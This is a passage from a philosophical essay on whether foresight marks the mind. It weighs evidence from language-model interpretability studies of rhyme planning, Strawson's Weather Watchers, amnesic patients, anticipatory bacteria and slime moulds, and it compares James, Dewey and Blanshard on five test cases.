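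Some grids contained a key and a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key every time and always reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. We can't tell from the route alone whether it had a weak goal of getting keys or picked up the key in case it was useful, as a person used to computer games might.

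Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some plans several moves long. After the model reasoned in words about its move, its activity carried less information about the general layout and later moves than before, and more about the very next move. The model's choices broadly fitted what the probes found.

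A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. The same problem arose with the neural activity that represents places ahead of a rat in a maze. Probes can still help explain failures. If the model's internal map puts the goal in the wrong place and the model goes there, we have reason to attribute the failure to an error in the map rather than a lack of purpose.

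Kagan and colleagues also think we must look inside the system, but for a different feature. They distinguish systems that simply react, systems that have memory but process information by fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes the rules. They argue that only the last kind can be agents, though they don't claim that every such system is one. This apparently excludes a chess program with fixed rules, even one that searches twenty moves ahead. The condition is therefore a poor test of foresight, though it may be a reasonable requirement for agency.

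### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers can get better evidence by changing something inside a system and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it would if the system were following a plan. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it might choose one plausible word after another and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

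The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".
2. They traced what had happened inside, using a simplified copy of the model made up of *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.
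3. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point. The model now wrote a line ending in "habit".
4. They suppressed the original rhyme and put in a feature for "green". The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", though it didn't rhyme.

They repeated this kind of substitution with 25 poems, and about 70 per cent of the time the model ended the line with the word they had put in.

Changing a feature before the line began led the model to a particular last word, with earlier words that fit it. This should not have happened if the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end. "Like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit", so the model had to change the earlier words as well. Before the line began, something in the model already represented the line's last word, and it helped select the words in between. In this limited respect, it functioned as an end-in-view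 in Dewey's sense.

Most poets heading for "green" after "grab it" would notice that the words don't rhyme and change course, but the model usually carried on, perhaps because the researchers had pushed it so hard towards "green". The experiment is good evidence that the model writes towards a chosen word, but much weaker evidence that it checks whether that word serves the larger aim of rhyming. The plan was also only one line long. Lindsey and colleagues add that their simplified copy only approximates the real model, and that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

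Arghal and colleagues cite this experiment and three other studies as evidence that language models plan ahead, but later work suggests that planning varies between models and tasks. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) tried the same poetry task on a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that it improvised. On programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even when the problems were similar.

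Jim Maar and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on many models and found signs of planning in some with only about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They altered a model's activity at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyming sound, such as "-ight". This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

The two results may be compatible, because favouring a sound is different from putting in a particular word. Before a model has selected "night" or "light", it could already represent that the line must end in "-ight", and this could affect the earlier words in the line.

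## Whether foresight is necessary or sufficient for mind

A language model can represent the last word of a line of verse before writing the line, and this helps to select the words in between. Someone who takes anticipation as the criterion of mind has to decide whether this shows that the model has a mind. The criterion combines two claims:

- *Necessity*: whatever has a mind acts on foresight.
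- *Sufficiency*: whatever acts on foresight has a mind.

A creature acts on foresight when a prediction helps select what it does. Foresight could be necessary for mind without being sufficient, in which case a creature without foresight has no mind, but a creature with plenty of it may not have one either. It could also be sufficient without being necessary, in which case any creature with foresight has a mind, but some minds will lack it.

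### Toothache, daydreams and tennis

A man lies awake with toothache. He has taken painkillers and can do nothing more until the dentist opens. He probably expects the pain to continue, but the pain is not itself an expectation, and it could hurt just as much if he had no thought of the future. Pain may well exist because it made our ancestors protect their injuries. That would explain why he feels it, but it wouldn't make the pain a prediction.

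Reverie is a similar case. A woman looking out of a train window remembers her grandmother's kitchen, then a song from the radio there, then the singer's odd hat. She isn't trying to reach any conclusion, and none of these thoughts helps her decide what to do.

A defender of necessity can reply that both people are still able to act on foresight. The man will ring the dentist at nine, and the woman will pick up her bag before her station. So the claim should be that whatever has a mind can act on foresight, even if it isn't doing so now. This revised claim fits both examples, but it doesn't explain why the man's toothache is mental and his digestion isn't, since both belong to somebody who can plan.

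Skilled action, a third apparent exception, counts against the necessity of foresight only if foresight has to be conscious or involve comparing alternatives. Experts often act without deliberating. A tennis player has about half a second to return a fast serve, which is too little time to compare several shots. But she still predicts where the ball will be, because she has to start her swing before it arrives. If the ball hits a bump and shoots sideways, she will miss because her prediction was wrong. Pure habit is a better exception, but people with habits can also plan.

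### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have minds but can't act. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't move and have no disposition to do anything. They are unlike people with complete paralysis, who would still reach for a glass of water if their bodies allowed it.

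Suppose a Watcher sees dark clouds, expects rain by evening and hopes for it. The clouds blow over, and it is disappointed. The Watcher made a prediction, but the prediction didn't help select any of its actions. It also wanted rain without having rain as an end, since it did nothing to bring rain about. If a Watcher is possible, even the revised claim that foresight is necessary for mind is false.

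Strawson's main target was the theory that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. In *Wanting and Affect*, a commentary on Strawson, Roughley says he thinks the story refutes this theory. He points out that people want many things they believe they can't influence, such as a win for their team. A mother may even want her child to apologise without being prompted, so that her doing nothing is part of what she wants.

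These examples show that somebody can have a particular want without being disposed to act on it, but not that a being could have wants if it were never disposed to act on any. The football fan would probably help her team if she thought she could, whereas a Watcher wouldn't. So the story depends on our finding the Watchers themselves believable, and they are believable largely because the weather pleases or disappoints them.

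Strawson therefore thought that wanting was closely tied to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley objects that this generalises from human beings, which Strawson had warned other philosophers against. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure too. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. Roughley thinks this is the core of wanting, which he describes as an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that...". He says the one capacity they couldn't lose is belief, because they need some conception of how things are.

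But a Watcher that only forecasts sun will also notice whether the weather matches its forecast. If sunshine neither pleases the Disaffected Watcher nor moves it to do anything, it is hard to see why its attitude counts as a wish for sun rather than just a thought about it. Strawson's original Watchers are more convincing for this reason.

Someone who thinks the criterion is necessary for mind might say that Watchers do perform mental acts. If a Watcher decides to think about the wind because it expects this to improve its forecast, it has chosen a mental act on the basis of a prediction. This seems right about that Watcher, but we can imagine another whose thoughts simply come to it, as the woman's do on the train. It would be very surprising if evolution produced such a creature, since its thoughts would do nothing to keep it alive. That gives us a reason to doubt that Watchers exist, but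 it doesn't show that they are impossible.

The example therefore counts more against Dewey's definition of mind than against James's mark of mind, because a mark can be reliable despite rare exceptions, and no actual Watchers are known.

### People who struggle to imagine tomorrow

Some people seem to have minds but little sense of their own future. H.M. lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed his hippocampus and some of the tissue around it. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review of research on such patients, reports that when asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". Another patient, K.C., appeared unable to imagine his personal future at all, though his brain damage was widespread.

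Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, studied this more systematically. They tested five men with amnesia whose brain damage seemed to be confined to the hippocampus on both sides. They compared them with ten healthy men, choosing two to match each patient in age, education and IQ. The experiment went like this:

1. The examiner read out a short cue, such as "Imagine you're lying on a white sandy beach in a beautiful tropical bay". A card on the desk reminded the man of the scene.
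2. He described what he imagined in as much detail as he could. The instructions were to invent something new and not to describe a memory.
3. He rated how vivid the scene was and how far he felt present in it. He also picked out statements that fitted his experience, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images".
4. The researchers combined these answers with a count of the details he had given and a judgement of the description's quality, to produce a score for richness from 0 to 60.

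Each man did this for ten scenes. Seven were ordinary places, such as a museum or a pub, and three were possible events in his own future, such as something that might happen next weekend.

| Average score | Patients | Healthy men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| References to where things were | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| Coherence of the scene in space | 0.10 | 3.68 |
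| Sense of being there (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 3.65 |

The difference in richness was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), and the pattern was the same for future events and ordinary places. The patients felt about as present in their scenes as the healthy men did, but their scenes tended to be collections of fragments. Giving one patient photographs, sounds and smells to work with did not make his scenes richer. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds an imagined experience together.

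The study was small, and the main scorer knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who didn't know, gave similar marks to the descriptions by one patient and one healthy man. One of the five patients, P01, did as well as the healthy men, perhaps because some of his hippocampus still worked. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, therefore tested Jon, who had been amnesic since childhood and, like P01, had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus. He could also construct such scenes. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes a third patient who could, and notes that researchers dispute how general the original finding is.

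Even if the finding holds for most adults with such damage, it doesn't show that they act without foresight. Nobody in the experiment had to choose anything. The patients were poor at describing detailed scenes, but Dewey's householder can work out that an open rain barrel will breed mosquitoes without imagining a detailed scene. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients with hippocampal damage two tasks that required thinking about how events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people. They could change the order of events, recombine their parts and arrive at plausible alternatives, although there was a subtle difference in how they did so.

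Foresight over a few seconds may survive as well. Someone who can't picture next weekend may still put out a hand to stop a closing door, and the patients in the 2007 study could follow instructions and answer questions about a scene for as long as it lasted. These patients are therefore good evidence against any test that requires imagining a distant personal future, but weak evidence against the claim that every mind can act on some prediction.

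The claim that foresight is necessary for mind is therefore most defensible when it is limited to minded behaviour. James applied his criterion only to action, so it doesn't have to cover toothache, daydreams or Watchers. But a creature that fails the test might then still have a mind, even though its behaviour gives no evidence of one.

### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in the intestines of mammals. Whenever a mammal swallows it, the temperature around it rises as soon as it enters the mouth, and the oxygen runs out later, when it reaches the gut. If the bacterium could treat warmth as a sign that oxygen was about to fall, it could prepare in advance to live without oxygen.

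*Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos et al., 2008) describes a test of this in bacteria, which were warmed from 25 to 37 °C while oxygen was kept high. The bacteria turned down the genes they use for living with oxygen, as if it were already disappearing. Across all their genes, the response to warming resembled the response to a loss of oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). For ultraviolet light and salt stress, the correlations were only −0.06 and 0.11, so the resemblance wasn't just a general response to disturbance.

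To test whether the chemistry of the cell ties the two responses together in any environment, the researchers reversed the natural order. Forty minutes after each warming they raised the oxygen, and forty minutes after each cooling they removed it. In fewer than a hundred generations, the bacteria were growing more than 50 per cent faster in the warm, oxygen-rich conditions. The correlation 44 minutes after warming had dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. So evolution could undo the link, as we would expect if the link had evolved because warmth used to predict a loss of oxygen. Tagkopoulos and his colleagues admit that some other regularity in the wild might have produced it.

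*Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar finding with two sugars. In the gut, *E. coli* meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later. The Weizmann Institute's account of the research, *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009), explains that lactose also partly switched on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose had no effect on the genes for lactose. If this were a general reaction to sugar, maltose should also have switched on the lactose genes. After several months with lactose and no maltose, the bacteria evolved to stop preparing for maltose. Mitchell and colleagues also found anticipation in yeast, and showed that exposure to the earlier stimulus helped the microbes cope with the later one.

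Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) have since produced new anticipatory regulation in *E. coli* by alternating rhamnose, a sugar, with the weedkiller paraquat for about 850 generations (*Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*).

In the first experiment, a bacterium in a warm, oxygen-filled flask prepares for an oxygen shortage that never comes. Its state fits the definition of a prediction just as well as the door-handle signal in the heating system did, and it helps determine what the bacterium does next. Most people don't think bacteria have minds. If they are right, acting on a prediction is not sufficient for having a mind.

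### Slime moulds that slow down on time

One could reply that no individual bacterium in these experiments learned anything. Bacteria with a useful mutation outgrew the others, and their descendants inherited it. Tagkopoulos and his colleagues call this "associative learning", but if anything learned, it was the lineage. Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the work with sugars, likewise says that in microbes evolution takes the place of conditioned learning. A burnt child changes his own behaviour after one burn, whereas a bacterium goes on making its preparations even if they are useless. So perhaps anticipation shows a mind only if the individual has acquired it.

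Slime moulds pose a problem for this proposal. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that crawls in search of food. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues (2008) briefly made the air around these moulds cooler and drier three times, at equal intervals, and the moulds slowed down each time. The air was then kept warm and damp, but the moulds often slowed down anyway when the fourth cold spell was due. The effect faded if no more cold spells came, but a single new one could bring it back, with about the same interval as before. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (2026) reports a similar result in another single-celled organism, which slowed down before the next expected exposure to blue light.

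The moulds had acquired this timing within hours, without a nervous system. Saigusa and colleagues proposed that the cell contains many chemical oscillations with different periods. Regular cold spells would bring those with a matching period into step. The oscillations would stay in step for a while after the cold spells stopped, so the cell would slow down when the next one was due. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* also traces the slime mould's ability to solve problems to changes in the rhythmic flow of its contents.

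This explanation leaves open whether the mould has a mind, since there is presumably also a mechanism behind what children learn from candles. But it does show that a simple mechanism can be enough to acquire anticipation. A household heating controller can also acquire it, by recording when people get up and then starting to warm the house half an hour earlier, and few people would call the controller a mind.

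A better reason to doubt that these microbes meet the criterion is that they anticipate *events*, whereas the criterion concerns anticipating *consequences*, especially those of one's own acts. A mould slows down when the air turns cold, and after some training it slows down early, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before their food arrived. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it has learned what slowing down does for it. One could investigate this by letting only moulds that kept moving escape the cold. If moulds trained this way sped up when the next cold spell was due, they would be doing more than repeating an old response early, though they might still have acquired a new habit without knowing what it achieves.

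We can therefore narrow the sufficiency claim to things that work out what would follow from their possible acts and choose accordingly. As far as anyone knows, bacteria and slime moulds then no longer count against it, but the heating controller that compared three plans before a visitor arrived still does. It seems more sensible to give up strict sufficiency and treat planning as evidence of mind than to insist that the controller has a very simple mind. Planning is good evidence in crows and rats, because the clearest examples of mindless planners are machines that people built to plan. It is harder to interpret in machines that have learned their own models, because we know less about how often such machines plan without a mind.

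Some biologists would extend the word "cognitive" to bacteria. *The cognitive cell* lists prediction among bacteria's cognitive abilities, and cites a species that begins to form spore-bearing structures when its food is declining, long before it starves. This use of the word is reasonable, but someone who asks whether the headless frog has a mind usually wants to know whether the acid hurts, and calling a bacterium's preparations cognitive doesn't tell us whether it can feel pain.

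### Consciousness and aboutness as rival marks

Consciousness is another possible mark of the mental. Strawson defines a mental being as one that can have experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. He includes people in dreamless sleep, who have all the equipment for experience but aren't using it.

One of Strawson's examples is a machine that sorts discs from squares by letting the discs fall through a round hole and the squares through a square one. When people sort discs from squares, we call it a mental ability. Strawson thinks the main reason we don't say this of machines is that we assume they experience nothing.

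This mark covers the pain of a toothache, which foresight misses. It also includes the Weather Watchers and excludes the heating controller, however many plans the controller compares, unless it feels something. It lets Strawson count unconscious beliefs as mental if they belong to a being that can have experiences. He says it is partly a matter of convenience which of that being's other unconscious processes count as mental. By this definition the sleeping geometer had a mind, but whether his work that night was itself mental would be partly for us to decide.

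Strawson says he is expounding an intuition, not arguing for it. One awkward result is that a process could be mental in a creature with experience, while a nearly identical process in a creature without any would not be. He admits that this position feels unstable. One could avoid the problem by denying that unconscious processes are mental even in people, and he suspects that a balanced view will swing between the two positions. The larger problem for a criterion of mind is that we can't observe consciousness in other creatures. Strawson thinks there is a sharp line between things that have experiences and things that don't, but that we can't be sure where it runs among amoebas, grubs and insects. An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever less once its food has spoiled, but she can't check in the same way whether the rat feels anything.

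The other rival is *intentionality*, the property of being about something. The German philosopher Franz Brentano made it the mark of the mental in 1874. A thought can be about Florence, or about something that doesn't exist. Every prediction is about a later event, so foresight is a special case of intentionality. Intentionality also covers regret, which is about the past, and a geometer's thoughts about triangles, which aren't about any time. A Watcher's hope for rain also has intentionality, whether or not the Watcher can act on it.

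Strawson thinks intentionality is the wrong mark of mind. One difficulty is that a toothache doesn't seem to be about anything. Some philosophers answer that pain represents damage to a part of the body. In support, they can point to people who feel pain in a foot they have lost, where the pain seems to misrepresent the location of the damage. But even if pain represents damage, a warning light on a dashboard might do so too, and this account leaves out how pain feels, which is what people mind most about a toothache.

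The other difficulty is that intentionality, or being about something, also belongs to things without minds. A road map is about roads, and a weather computer's output is about frost. Defenders usually reply that maps and computers get their meaning from the people who make and use them. That reply doesn't work for the bacterium, because nobody gave its chemistry a meaning. If its response to warmth is about a coming loss of oxygen, intentionality needs a further condition to exclude the bacterium, just as foresight does. If the response isn't about that loss, the bacterium doesn't predict anything, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that foresight is sufficient for mind.

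### Five cases

James's test for mind was whether a creature finds a new route to the same end. Dewey's was whether it responds to doubt guided by signs of what may follow, and Blanshard's was whether an end, conscious or not, controls what it does. The frog in the table has an intact brain, and the bacterium is *E. coli*. For each philosopher, some verdicts apply his test to cases he did not discuss.

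| | James | Dewey | Blanshard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No. It has one means, and keeps using it even if someone swaps the heater for a cooler. | No. Cold starts the boiler, but nothing is in doubt and cold signifies nothing to the thermostat. | Probably not. A setting governs it, but people supplied the setting, whereas the elm's drive is its own. |
| Bacterium | Probably not. It reaches food by many paths, but it changes direction at random and doesn't choose a means. | No. It prepares for what comes next, as the willow does, but it never hesitates or investigates. | Barely. He calls mere life "incipient mind". |
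| Frog | Yes. It swims down, away from the air, to get round the rim of the jar. | Yes on his 1929 account, if it explores because the way out is in doubt. No on his 1925 account, because it has no language. | Yes, to a low degree. Ends govern what it does, though it has no explicit thought of them. |
| Sleeping problem-solver | Yes, judging by the proof he wrote. But James ties ends to consciousness, so he would have to suppose that the man was conscious and forgot. | Yes. What he has learnt about geometry is at work in settling a problem, and Dewey doesn't require him to be aware of it. | Yes. The end he went to bed with still governs his reasoning. |
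| Weather Watcher | No verdict. The test covers mind only where action comes in. | No. Clouds may lead it to expect rain, but nothing it does depends on this. | Yes, if it is trying to understand the weather, because that end requires no movement. |
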